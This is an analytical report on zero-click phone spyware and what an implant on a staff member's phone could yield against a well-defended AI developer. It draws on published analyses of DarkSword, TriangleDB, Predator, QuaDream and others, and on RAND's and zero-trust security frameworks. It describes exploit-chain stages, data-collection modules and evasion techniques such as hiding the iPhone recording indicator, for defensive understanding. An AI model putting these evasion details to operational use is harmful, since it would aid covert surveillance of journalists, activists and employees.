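# What a zero-click phone implant yields against a well-defended organization

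## Phone spyware and what an AI developer protects

A zero-click implant is spyware that reaches a phone without any action by the phone's owner. Once running, it can read messages and files, switch on the microphone, track the phone's location and send what it gathers to its operators. Most of the many publicly known victims are journalists, activists and politicians. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Apple was sending alerts across more than half the world's countries. The same tools work on an engineer's phone, but it is less clear how much an attacker gains when the engineer's employer guards its own systems well. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a useful case because they hold things that foreign intelligence services would plausibly want and because security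 researchers have described in some detail what protecting those things would take.

### From exploit chain to implant

A modern phone runs each app in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps the app away from other apps' data and most of the system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these restrictions, so one software flaw seldom gives an attacker much. An attacker who breaks into the browser controls only part of it and needs more flaws to get out. An exploit chain is a series of flaws that an attacker uses one after another to take control of the whole device.

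Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes one such chain against iPhones stage by stage. The browser loads a web page containing hostile code, which exploits a memory error in the part of Safari that runs programs embedded in web pages, then bypasses a check that Apple's chips make on code addresses. The attacker can now run their own code, but only inside the process that draws web pages, which Apple restricts tightly because it handles untrusted content. The chain uses a flaw in graphics code to reach the browser's graphics process, which is slightly less restricted, and another flaw to reach a system service for playing media, which is less restricted still. From there it attacks the kernel and gains the ability to read and change the phone's memory. The payload, which is the implant, starts only after that. DarkSword includes exploits for six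 flaws but uses only five on any one phone, because the browser flaw it exploits depends on the version of iOS. Apple had fixed all six by iOS 26.3.

DarkSword arrived through a web page, so the victim had to visit a site. A zero-click attack in the strict sense starts with a message or call that the phone processes in the background. Mascellino (2026), in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, reported a recent case in which Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, arrived through iMessage. Advertisements that attack the phone as they load fall between the two, and people disagree about what to call them. Parker (2026), writing for the phone-security vendor iVerify, calls them half-click attacks in *Half-Click Attacks*. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, used the older term, zero-click,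 for ads that infected the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. The delivery method determines which flaws the attacker needs and how much the victim's caution could have helped, but it makes little difference after infection, because an implant that controls the kernel has much the same powers however it arrived.

Those powers include reading encrypted chats in apps such as WhatsApp. End-to-end encryption protects a message between one phone and another, so that neither the network nor the app company's servers can read it. But the recipient's phone must decrypt the message to display it, and the app usually also keeps a copy in a local database. The sandbox normally stops other programs from opening that database. An implant that controls the kernel can read the messages without breaking the encryption, either by lifting that restriction or by taking a picture of the screen.

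An iPhone protects passwords and keys better than chats, in two places that work differently. One is the keychain, an encrypted store where the phone keeps passwords, cryptographic keys and login tokens for its apps. Each app can ordinarily see only its own entries, and the encryption depends partly on the owner's passcode, so a thief with a locked, freshly restarted phone gets little out of it. An implant can get much more because it runs while the owner is using the phone, when the system is constantly decrypting entries for apps, and it can have entries decrypted too. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists the keychain among the data that one DarkSword payload collected. The attacker can copy any entry obtained in readable form and use it on another machine.

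Secure hardware is a separate chip or chip region that uses secret keys without releasing them to the main system. On an iPhone it holds a secret unique to the device, checks the owner's face or fingerprint, and can create private keys that never leave it. The main system sends it data, and it returns only a signature. Controlling the kernel does not by itself let an attacker copy such a key. It may let the attacker request signatures for as long as the implant stays on the phone, though many keys also require a face, a fingerprint or the passcode each time. An attacker can therefore copy a login secret from the keychain and keep it after the implant is gone, but can use one in secure hardware only on the phone. Android phones make a similar division under other names.

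The operators of phone spyware are government customers of commercial vendors, state services running their own campaigns, and, more recently, criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a single iPhone exploit kit through all three kinds of operator within one year. A surveillance vendor's customer was using it in February 2025. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year a profit-seeking group in China was spreading it through fake finance and cryptocurrency sites. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the kit spread, but sees signs of a second-hand market. Criminal use became widely known during 2026. In October, Sabin's *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (2026) described an employee of a financial institution who scrolled past a soccer advertisement on Instagram.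 The ad set off an attack that stole the employee's login credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. Government-grade spyware is also still in use. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) counts at least 14 people targeted with advanced spyware in Serbia in 2026 alone.

### What the developer guards, and how

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the asset that gets the most attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, explains that they are the product of all the expensive inputs, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. An outsider would need all of those inputs to reproduce the weights, but a thief would need only computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and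 nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that newer models have long since exceeded. The weights of a frontier model also fill terabytes, which makes them harder to remove unnoticed.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. These insights include new architectures and training methods, and ways to improve a model after its main training or run the finished model faster. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences, so they exist in conversations and in people's heads as well as in files.

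A developer also has source code, which overlaps with the insights but is worth stealing for its own sake, and plans, including release dates, chip purchases and negotiating positions. It has unreleased findings, which might be research results, safety test results or security flaws in other people's software. It also has credentials (passwords, keys and tokens), which matter only because of the systems they open.

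Here, a "well-defended" developer is one that gives its staff managed laptops, whose settings and software it enforces and checks, and expects them to do company work on those laptops. Staff log in with passkeys or security keys, which resist phishing because they respond only to the real site. A fake login page therefore captures nothing reusable, whereas an attacker could use a stolen one-time code until it expired. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can access only what its owner's job requires. Software monitors laptops, accounts and network traffic for unusual behavior, and somebody acts on the alerts. The model weights stay on servers, and most staff who use a model do so through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights file.

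Most of this is ordinary good practice for a technology company, and a developer can do all of it and still have a loose phone policy. One company manages every phone that can access its email, another lets people read work chat on personal devices, and a third keeps phones out of the rooms where sensitive research happens. The same implant would yield quite different things at each company.

### RAND's scale of attackers

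How strong the defenses need to be depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Budget, up to | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with some security skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
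| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of mixed professions, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
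| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the strongest states rank highest |

Each class has a matching security level, also from 1 to 5. A system at level 3 can likely thwart class 3 operations, and the same pattern holds up to level 4. For level 5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most class 5 operations. A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

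The budgets need careful interpretation for phone exploits. RAND notes that an exploit's market price is a poor guide to what it costs a state to use one, since states build such capabilities once and use them many times. Resale can also give attackers exploits they could not afford to develop. The criminals who ended up with Coruna look like class 3 attackers, and they probably could not have developed its 23 exploits on a class 3 budget.

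The tools that reached them were old, though. Coruna worked on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, which dates from December 2023, and it stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often abuse. It would not have worked against a company that forces updates on its phones. DarkSword is harder to dismiss, because attackers used three of its six flaws before Apple had fixed them. But the fixes had been out for months by the time a variant appeared in the Instagram attack, which Parker also describes. Attacking a fully updated phone probably still requires the resources of class 4 or 5, or a vendor willing to sell to the attacker.

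### Four things a phone might yield

When RAND asked experts to rate attack methods, it counted a method as successful only if it directly helped the attacker toward stealing the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. The same test makes sense for phones. Taking complete control of a phone is technically impressive, but by itself it gives the attacker only that phone. Whether it harms the employer depends on what the attacker can carry over from the phone, and there are four candidates.

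Stolen credentials are the most direct way into company systems. An attacker can act as the employee if the phone holds a password, one-time code or session token (the secret that keeps a user logged in) that a company system will accept. The main obstacles are phishing-resistant logins and managed devices, since a system that also checks which machine is connecting may reject a valid password.

An attacker with an implant on an employee's phone may learn about an unreleased result or a training method without accessing a company server, because the employee talks near the phone, writes on it and carries it to meetings. Laptop security doesn't prevent this. The controls that help are rules about what people discuss near a phone and need-to-know limits on what any one employee could reveal.

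Leverage over people is an older aim of espionage. A phone can reveal an employee's debts, medical worries, affairs and complaints about the boss, which an attacker can use to blackmail the employee or judge whether they might take a bribe. RAND lists both extortion and bribery among the ways of stealing model weights. Because the employee then supplies the access, the relevant controls are programs for detecting insider threats and a safe way for staff to report being approached.

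An attacker could try to move from the phone to another machine through a shared network, a cable, a paired laptop or the software that manages company devices, and continue from there until they reach something valuable. Unlike a stolen password, which works from anywhere, this approach depends on how the company has connected its equipment. Each separation between the phone, the laptop and the servers that hold the weights is another barrier the attacker has to break.

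## What documented implants collect from a phone

The best public evidence about phone implants is recovered code, which shows analysts what data an implant reads, what triggers the reading and what makes it stop. Analysts seldom recover this code, because an exploit chain downloads the implant last, from a server the attackers control. In 2021 researchers examining iTunes backups found FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that delivered Pegasus, but they never saw the implant itself. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research blog, the server holding it was out of reach by then.

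Phone logs are weaker evidence. They may show that an implant ran on certain dates and contacted a certain server without showing what it took. Brochures and official statements are weaker still, since vendors have reasons to exaggerate what a product does and governments have reasons to play it down. Even recovered code shows only what an implant can do, such as record sound, and not whether anyone used that ability on a particular phone at a particular time.

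### Which implants researchers have taken apart

TriangleDB is the fullest public case. Kaspersky found it in Operation Triangulation, a campaign that targeted iPhones, including those of Kaspersky's own staff. The company's researchers spent about half a year recovering the stages of the attack and published their analysis of the implant in 2023. TriangleDB arrives through an invisible iMessage attachment, so it is strictly zero-click, and it runs only in memory. The main program accepts 24 commands. Several manage the implant itself, such as by changing how long it sleeps between contacts with its server. The others deal with files, running processes, the keychain, location, and extra modules that the operators load for tasks the main program can't do.

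A later Securelist article describes what the operators did once the implant had reported in. They fetched crash logs and databases that might contain the Apple ID that sent the malicious message, then deleted those files from the phone. Next, they told the implant to watch a temporary folder and upload any file whose name matched one of six patterns. The modules saved their results in that folder under matching names, with separate patterns for different kinds of data, such as microphone recordings and location. Kaspersky could not tell what two of the patterns were for, so there may be modules that nobody outside the operation has seen.

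The three payloads that Google Threat Intelligence Group found with DarkSword are newer and differ a good deal from one another, although the same exploit chain delivered them:

- GHOSTBLADE, which the suspected Russian group used in Ukraine, gathers a large amount of stored data and does not run continuously.
- GHOSTKNIFE, which attackers spread to people in Saudi Arabia through a Snapchat-themed website, takes messages, browser data and location history, and can also take screenshots and record sound.
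- GHOSTSABER belongs to the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense and turned up in attacks in Turkey and Malaysia. It is a general-purpose tool with which operators can search files and databases and run new code. Several of its commands, including those for recording sound and sending the current location, have nothing working behind them. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that a further module, downloaded later, supplies the missing parts.

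Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analyzed two Android components of Predator, an implant sold by Intellexa, but could not obtain a third, which it believes holds the core spying functions. The Hacker News (2025) summarizes Google's findings on an iPhone version from a 2023 attack in Egypt. Google has since released samples from that attack, and iVerify has used them to extend its own analysis. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reproduces a leaked sales brochure. Amnesty International concluded with high confidence that the leaked files are genuine, but a sales brochure may exaggerate what the product can do.

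The iPhone spyware made by the Israeli company QuaDream is a less famous implant, but it is better documented than most. Microsoft obtained two samples and shared them with the Citizen Lab, whose *Sweet QuaDreams* report lists the larger sample's capabilities.

Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon Solutions, is known mainly through logs and testimony. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* confirmed an infection on a journalist's iPhone because the phone had made requests to a server with Paragon's distinctive fingerprint. This evidence identifies the spyware but not what it collected. There is also surprisingly little public information about Pegasus, given how well known it is. Researchers captured a complete version in 2016 that could record calls and the phone's surroundings and read messages from many chat apps, but that version is now ten years old.

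### Messages

Many iPhone apps store their data in SQLite databases, so an attacker can write one program to copy messages and adapt it to each app with small changes. TriangleDB's developers did this with database modules that share a codebase and differ in the queries they run. The data these modules collected included WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages. GHOSTBLADE takes WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage data, along with contacts and an index of the owner's email.

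GHOSTSABER's operators can run any query against any database on the phone or have the implant upload all the files of an app they name, so it doesn't need a separate module for each app. They could therefore request the files of a workplace chat app such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, even though the published analyses mention no module written for one.

Cisco Talos found that Predator on Android loosens the access permissions on 26 folders belonging to apps and the owner's media, then copies files into its own working folder, probably for upload. On phones from four manufacturers, it also copies the databases of contacts, calls and text messages, and lists the contents of folders belonging to Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Gmail and other apps.

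A copied database holds only what the app has kept on the phone. Messages that the app deletes on a timer will usually be missing unless the implant copied them first, and an app that stores its history on a server may keep only recent messages on the phone. An implant can get around this by capturing what is displayed or typed. GHOSTKNIFE takes screenshots, and Predator's iPhone version logs keystrokes.

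An implant can also get around end-to-end encryption by running inside the chat app. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) found signs that Graphite had loaded itself into WhatsApp on Android phones in Italy, and on one phone into two other apps, including a popular messaging app. The evidence for what Graphite collected from chat apps is an official admission. *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists* reports that Italy's foreign intelligence agency used Graphite to get both stored and real-time messages from end-to-end encrypted apps. That account is based on COPASIR's *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services. Committee members visited two agencies and searched the spyware's database and audit log themselves,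 so their report is much stronger evidence than a vendor's claims.

Message theft is the best documented ability of these implants. Separate teams have found code for it in implants from different makers, on both iPhones and Android phones.

### Calls

Like an encrypted message, an encrypted call is exposed on the phone itself. The phone has to turn the call's data into sound before anyone can hear it, and an implant that controls the phone's audio software can copy the sound at that point. *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) analyzes the Predator module that does this for internet calls on iPhones. The module attaches itself to the functions that convert audio from one format to another, works out the call's sampling rate, and writes the sound to a file. Because those functions belong to iOS, the method probably doesn't depend much on whether the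 call is in WhatsApp, Signal or a meeting app.

Predator's Android components can record from the microphone, the earpiece and internet calls. The QuaDream implant also records phone calls, so call recording appears in code from two vendors. Researchers have not reported a similar ability in TriangleDB. GHOSTBLADE collects the call log but not call audio. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists "recordings" among the data GHOSTKNIFE takes but does not specify whether these include calls.

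The main limit is that an implant usually cannot recover the audio of calls made before it was installed, because phones do not ordinarily record calls. It can still read the call log, which shows who was on earlier calls and how long they lasted.

### Microphone

TriangleDB's microphone module records sound in the room around the phone. After the operators load it onto the phone, the module decrypts a settings file that specifies how long to record. Kaspersky thinks the "3h" in the module's internal name stands for three hours, the default. The module records only if the battery is more than 10% charged. While recording, it compresses the sound with a format designed for speech, encrypts it and saves it for the main implant to collect.

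The module stops recording when storage runs low, and it can be set to stop when the screen turns on. Another setting determines whether it may record while someone is capturing the phone's system logs, as a forensic analyst would. Each recording includes a short code giving the reason it ended, so the operators can tell a full session from an interrupted one.

Data volume is a fairly weak limit on audio recording. Kaspersky does not give the compression rate, but at 15 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for speech, three hours of talk would be about 20 megabytes, less than many short videos. The operators can also set TriangleDB to upload only over Wi-Fi, which keeps the uploads off the mobile data bill.

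Since iOS 14, released in 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot at the top of the screen when an app uses the microphone and a green one when it uses the camera. Ordinary apps cannot suppress these dots, so the owner might in principle notice the recording. TriangleDB's screen setting would prevent this, because the dots are not visible when the screen is off. The setting may originally have had another purpose, since some of the modules contain code for iOS versions that were common before 2015.

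Predator hides the dots that iOS shows when the camera or microphone is on. When either one switches on or off, iOS sends an update to the process that draws the home screen and the status bar. Predator intercepts that update and clears the reference to the object that should receive it. In Objective-C, the language involved, a message sent to an empty reference is dropped without an error, so the status bar doesn't change and the phone works normally. One interception covers both dots because iOS combines the updates from all its sensors before it draws anything. Avraham and Ke also found leftover code for a clumsier method that needed two interceptions.

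Hiding the dot works only after an exploit chain has given the attackers control of the kernel and the ability to insert code into system processes, so a malicious app from the App Store could not do it. Predator's module for recording internet calls has no code to hide the dot, and Avraham and Ke infer that operators have to turn the hiding on first. An operator who forgot would leave the orange dot showing, but employees can't count on that mistake.

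GHOSTKNIFE, the QuaDream implant and Predator on Android can all record from the microphone too. GHOSTSABER has a command named for microphone recording but no code to carry it out. *Italy admits hacking activists with Israeli spyware Paragon* reports COPASIR's finding that the version of Graphite Italy received could not activate the microphone or camera. This fits a description quoted by Citizen Lab, which says the product gives access to messaging apps without taking over the whole phone.

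But it may describe only what Paragon delivered to Italy. WhatsApp's lawyers sent the Italian cybersecurity agency a final report on the incident in February 2025. According to COPASIR's summary, the report indicated that other parts of the affected phones may have been compromised and did not rule out infection of the entire device. An implant that infects the entire device could in principle do more than its customer has paid for.

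### Camera

Two of these implants contain code for taking pictures. The QuaDream sample can use the front or back camera. On iPhones, Predator has a module that searches the system's camera software for a particular internal function. The function has no public name, so the module identifies it by its pattern of instructions, then bypasses the check that would normally refuse access. Cisco Talos only presumes that Predator can take pictures on Android, and believes the code is in a component it could not obtain.

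TriangleDB requests permission from the operating system to use the camera, but its main program never uses it. Kaspersky suggests that a module might, but has not described such a module. None of the three DarkSword payloads has a documented camera function.

The live camera is probably the least useful sensor for spying on an office. A phone spends most of the day in a pocket or flat on a desk, where its cameras capture little more than the ceiling. Pictures the owner has already taken are more promising, since people photograph things they want to remember.

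### Location

An implant can request the phone's current location or copy its stored location history. TriangleDB requests the current location and gets coordinates, altitude, speed and direction of travel. By default it does this only while the screen is off, probably because iOS can show an arrow when something uses the phone's location. Operators can override this default.

A separate TriangleDB module collects location data more thoroughly by posing as a system component that already has permission to use location. It also reads the codes that identify the mobile network and the cell the phone is connected to. Kaspersky thinks this is partly a fallback for when the phone has no satellite signal, as often happens indoors. The cell gives a much rougher position, which can place someone in a district but not in a particular meeting room.

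GHOSTBLADE and GHOSTKNIFE copy the phone's stored location history, and GHOSTBLADE also copies the list of Wi-Fi networks the phone has used. An attacker with a few minutes of access can therefore learn about the owner's movements before the infection. The copied history ends when the copying does, and GHOSTBLADE does not remain on the phone to record later movements.

The QuaDream implant also tracks location. Predator's brochure lists location tracking, but Cisco Talos did not find it in the code it could examine. GHOSTSABER's location command is empty, like its microphone command.

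### Files and photos

Phones hold thousands of files that an attacker doesn't want, so an implant's operators need a way to select the useful ones. TriangleDB can list a folder, report a file's size and dates, and fetch a single file. Its operators can also fetch every file whose name matches a pattern, such as containing a certain word. One command monitors a folder and collects matching files as they change, so an attacker interested in one project could set it up once and receive the files automatically.

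GHOSTSABER also searches for files by name pattern, and the QuaDream implant finds files with specified characteristics. GHOSTBLADE instead takes a fixed set of data consisting of iCloud Drive files, the databases behind the Notes and Calendar apps, browsing history, health data and cryptocurrency wallets, which is an odd mixture for an espionage group. Of these, a competitor would probably be most interested in an engineer's notes and calendar.

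Photos take up much more space than text, so the developers of these tools have found ways to send less data. GHOSTSABER can send thumbnails from a chosen period, so that an operator could look through them and request the full versions of a few. A TriangleDB module skips the images and takes the information the phone has already generated about them, including the names and estimated ages of the people in them and any text it has recognized. If an employee photographs a whiteboard, the phone may turn the writing into searchable text, and the attacker can take a few hundred bytes instead of several megabytes.

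Several recovered implants contain code for stealing files, so there is little doubt that implants have this ability. The limit is usually what the phone stores, not access to it. A document that an employee has only viewed through a company app may leave a partial copy or none, and a file in cloud storage can't be taken from the phone if no copy was saved there.

### Passwords and login codes

The keychain is the most concentrated source of credentials an implant can copy. Many of its entries stay encrypted until the owner unlocks the phone, so TriangleDB waits until then to read it, usually not for long.

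TriangleDB takes entries from four tables of the keychain database:

- Generic passwords, a broad category in which apps store their own secrets. These include login tokens and can include the secret from which an app computes one-time codes.
- Internet passwords, which belong to particular websites and servers.
- Cryptographic keys.
- Certificates, which a device can present to prove its identity. A company may install one on an employee's phone so that it can join the office Wi-Fi or a private network. Together with the matching private key, a certificate is as good as a password.

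Private keys held in secure hardware are the exception, so the value of a dump depends heavily on which kind of key each app and employer uses.

Kaspersky found a second keychain module that duplicates the main program's keychain function and borrows much of its code from a public project. Kaspersky could not explain why the attackers wanted both. The QuaDream implant can copy and delete keychain entries. GHOSTBLADE takes the keychain, saved Wi-Fi passwords and Safari cookies, which often contain session tokens. GHOSTSABER has an "UnwrapKey" command, which suggests an interest in encrypted secrets, but the command does nothing.

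Predator's brochure advertises access to stored passwords. The public code supports that claim only indirectly, through the iPhone version's keystroke logger, which would capture a password as the owner typed it. The Android version can also add the attackers' own certificate to those the phone trusts. Cisco Talos says this lets the spyware decrypt web traffic in the browser, which would include any password the owner enters there. The developers left the system-wide certificates alone, which Cisco Talos thinks was because a mistake there could make the phone unstable and alert the victim.

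An implant that reads text messages also reads one-time codes sent by text, without any special tool. It has to do so quickly, because most codes expire within minutes.

QuaDream's implant could generate iCloud login codes valid for future dates. An iPhone can generate these codes for its owner, using the phone's clock. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023) reports that the implant took over the component that generates them and gave it false dates, so the attackers could collect codes for later days while they had access to the phone. Citizen Lab suspects that the purpose was to go on taking data directly from iCloud. Fossaceca (2023) described a similar method in a conference talk. Apple's code-generating process is hard to reverse-engineer, so the attackers insert their own program code into it and use it to calculate the login codes.

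This is the most striking login feature in any public sample, but its use is limited. It works only on Apple accounts, and an attacker would normally still need the password, which the keychain might supply. Citizen Lab based the finding on functions in the code and does not describe a case in which someone used the codes against a victim.

### Implant by implant

In the table, "shown" means that analysts found working code for an ability in a recovered implant. "Claimed" covers brochures, official admissions, press descriptions, and commands for which analysts found only a name. "Not known" means that the published analyses give no sign of the ability, though the implant may still have it. "Calls" means call audio, and "login codes" means codes that the implant generates, not codes it reads in text messages.

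GHOSTSABER and the QuaDream implant are listed as reading messages because they can query the databases where apps keep them. Predator's row combines its iPhone and Android versions, and no single sample contains everything in it. The Pegasus row refers to the 2021 version, whose code researchers did not recover, and is based on the common description of Pegasus as taking complete control of a phone.

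| Implant | Messages | Calls | Microphone | Camera | Location | Files | Passwords | Login codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleDB | shown | not known | shown | not known | shown | shown | shown | not known |
| GHOSTBLADE | shown | not known | not known | not known | shown | shown | shown | not known |
| GHOSTKNIFE | shown | not known | shown | not known | shown | not known | not known | not known |
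| GHOSTSABER | shown | not known | claimed | not known | claimed | shown | not known | not known |
| Predator | shown | shown | shown | shown | claimed | shown | claimed | not known |
| QuaDream's implant | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Graphite | claimed | not known | not known | not known | not known | not known | not known | not known |
| Pegasus (2021) | claimed | claimed | claimed | claimed | claimed | claimed | claimed | not known |

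## Three views of what a staff member's phone is worth to an attacker

An implant has the same abilities on any phone, but security specialists disagree about how much an attacker would gain from one on a staff member's phone at a well-defended company. Spyware researchers and phone-security firms tend to think the phone exposes nearly everything its owner sees or does. People who design corporate networks think a compromised phone should give an attacker access to very little, because a good design assumes that attackers will take over some devices. Analysts who study the theft of AI research think the most valuable thing may be what staff know, which an attacker could overhear without entering any company system. Most of these people were not writing specifically about AI developers' phones, so applying their arguments to those phones takes some inference.

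### The phone exposes nearly everything

iVerify (2025) made this argument in a post about suspicious crashes on iPhones, some of which belonged to people linked to AI companies. Once an attacker controls the phone, the company wrote, "it doesn't matter what channel is being used to communicate". That applies to Signal, Gmail and any other secure app. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) agrees. TechSpot's *New CISA alert* reports the agency's warning that attackers leave the encryption alone and read messages before or after it is applied.

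Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, went further in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He said operators of the most advanced spyware can do "more than a user can do without the user knowing". They can alter files and get into the owner's cloud account, so the loss may include data that was never on the phone. Deibert compared this with older surveillance, when police had to tap a landline or hide a tracker in a car. Phones and their apps already track most of what their owners do, so an attacker gets all of it at once.

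iVerify sells software that looks for signs of infection, so it benefits when companies worry about their phones. It also has a tie to a frontier developer: in April 2026 iVerify announced that it was the only mobile security company in the first group of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program. The Citizen Lab has no such product, but Deibert was describing the most powerful spyware, and some implants do less. The three DarkSword payloads, for example, have no documented camera function.

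In a related argument, Shaheen, Shively and colleagues (2026) warn in *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that a single compromised phone can create significant legal exposure for the employer because of the credentials, communications and financial information on it. The company's potential loss may be large even if the attacker finds nothing useful.

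According to iVerify's *Beyond MDM*, the mobile device management software a company may already use can enforce password rules and wipe a lost phone, but it can't detect an attack. In another iVerify post, co-founder Rocky Cole complains that phone makers, unlike the makers of other work devices, don't give security teams the system data they need to check for attacks themselves. Cole has also called for shared standards for detecting threats on phones in an opinion piece for Security Magazine. Such standards would probably be good for iVerify's business, but the technical complaint is fair, at least for iPhones, because the sandbox that stops a malicious app from reading other apps' data restricts a security app in the same way.

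How much of this applies to an AI developer depends on what its staff do on their phones. A journalist or activist may keep sources, drafts and contacts there. A research engineer writes code on a managed laptop and runs experiments on servers, and may use the phone only for email, chat and a calendar. An implant on that phone would reveal much about the engineer's work, but it would not capture the code on the laptop's screen unless the phone's camera was pointed at it.

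### The phone opens little if the company planned for its loss

Under zero trust, a company does not trust a device or account just because it is on the office network or belongs to the company. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that sells no security products, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) advise designers to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They compare the area behind a security check to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust makes that area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each protected resource.

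Suppose an attacker uses a recruiter's infected phone to request a research document. The request reaches a gateway, and a separate program called the policy engine decides whether to allow it. It can consider the account's permissions, the phone's software version, the time and place of the request, and how the account normally behaves. Recruiters don't need research documents, so the policy engine refuses the request even though the login is valid. When it approves a request, the phone gets a session with that one resource and needs a new decision for the next. Rose and colleagues suggest that a company might let remote staff open their email and calendars but not a personnel database.

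Google built a system of this kind for its own employees. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the system, says the work began after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explains that an attacker who gets past the outer defenses of a conventional network can reach the company's internal systems fairly easily. Google therefore set out to do without a privileged internal network and move its applications onto the internet, where every user has to pass the same checks. Google also has a commercial interest in the idea, which Saltonstall (2017), in *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, describes as the basis of a product for Google's cloud customers.

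A later paper also called *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google decides what a device can access. An inventory gathers data about each device from more than 15 sources, and a program uses the data to assign the device to a trust tier. Each application requires a minimum tier. A high tier might require encryption, the latest security patches and working management software. A device that lacks a critical patch may be able to contact only the services that would fix it, and a stolen device can lose all access. Google once blocked every device that might have been vulnerable to Stagefright, a group of Android flaws, before those devices made a request.

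Login keys held in hardware are meant to stop an attacker from using a copied login to avoid these checks. Google identifies each device by a certificate and lowers the trust tier if the same certificate appears on another device. Keys in secure hardware give stronger protection, because an attacker can use them only through the infected phone. A separate security key is better still, since the implant can't use it unless the owner connects it to the phone. A company can lose much of this benefit by also accepting weaker logins, such as codes sent by text.

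Even with all of this in place, an attacker can probably open whatever the owner can open on the phone. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with valid credentials may still reach everything the account is permitted to use, and they expect attackers to choose their targets accordingly. That access could be broad. Osborn and colleagues wrote that phones at Google needed the same levels of access as other devices because they had to be able to do the same tasks.

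It is also unclear whether trust tiers would catch an implant. A phone infected through an unknown flaw could still have encryption, current patches and working management software, and so keep its high tier.

### The prize is what people know

An attacker who wants algorithmic insights may only need to listen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Model weights are hard to steal partly because the files are so large, but the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, is simple enough that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call. The RAND team lists phones among the devices an attacker could use to watch or listen to research.

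Insights can also be more useful to a thief than weights. Stolen weights provide one model that works immediately, but a better training method can improve every model the thief builds later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who had learned the technique before it was published could have made any language model they trained much more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

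Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee on OpenAI's Superalignment team (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024), makes a similar case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He estimated that stealing the leading American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and wrote that many of these secrets could be passed on in a short conversation.

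Aschenbrenner mentions phones only once, when he lists breaking into any iPhone or Mac with just a phone number among the things states can do. The public evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because each documented exploit chain worked only on certain software versions. He also doesn't discuss what an attacker would find on the phone. His essays therefore support the view that attackers are after knowledge much better than the view that a phone exposes everything.

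RAND, a nonprofit, says it funded the study from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and that donors had no influence on the findings. Aschenbrenner was campaigning for the labs to adopt much stricter security with the government's help, so he had a reason to stress how careless they were.

This argument is limited by what the attacker can use and what the employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is worth much less to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Aschenbrenner thinks that many employees may know the basic idea behind a breakthrough but only dozens need to know the key details of its implementation. An attacker listening to an arbitrary employee would therefore probably hear the idea more often than the details, although even the idea could save a competitor months of trying the wrong things.

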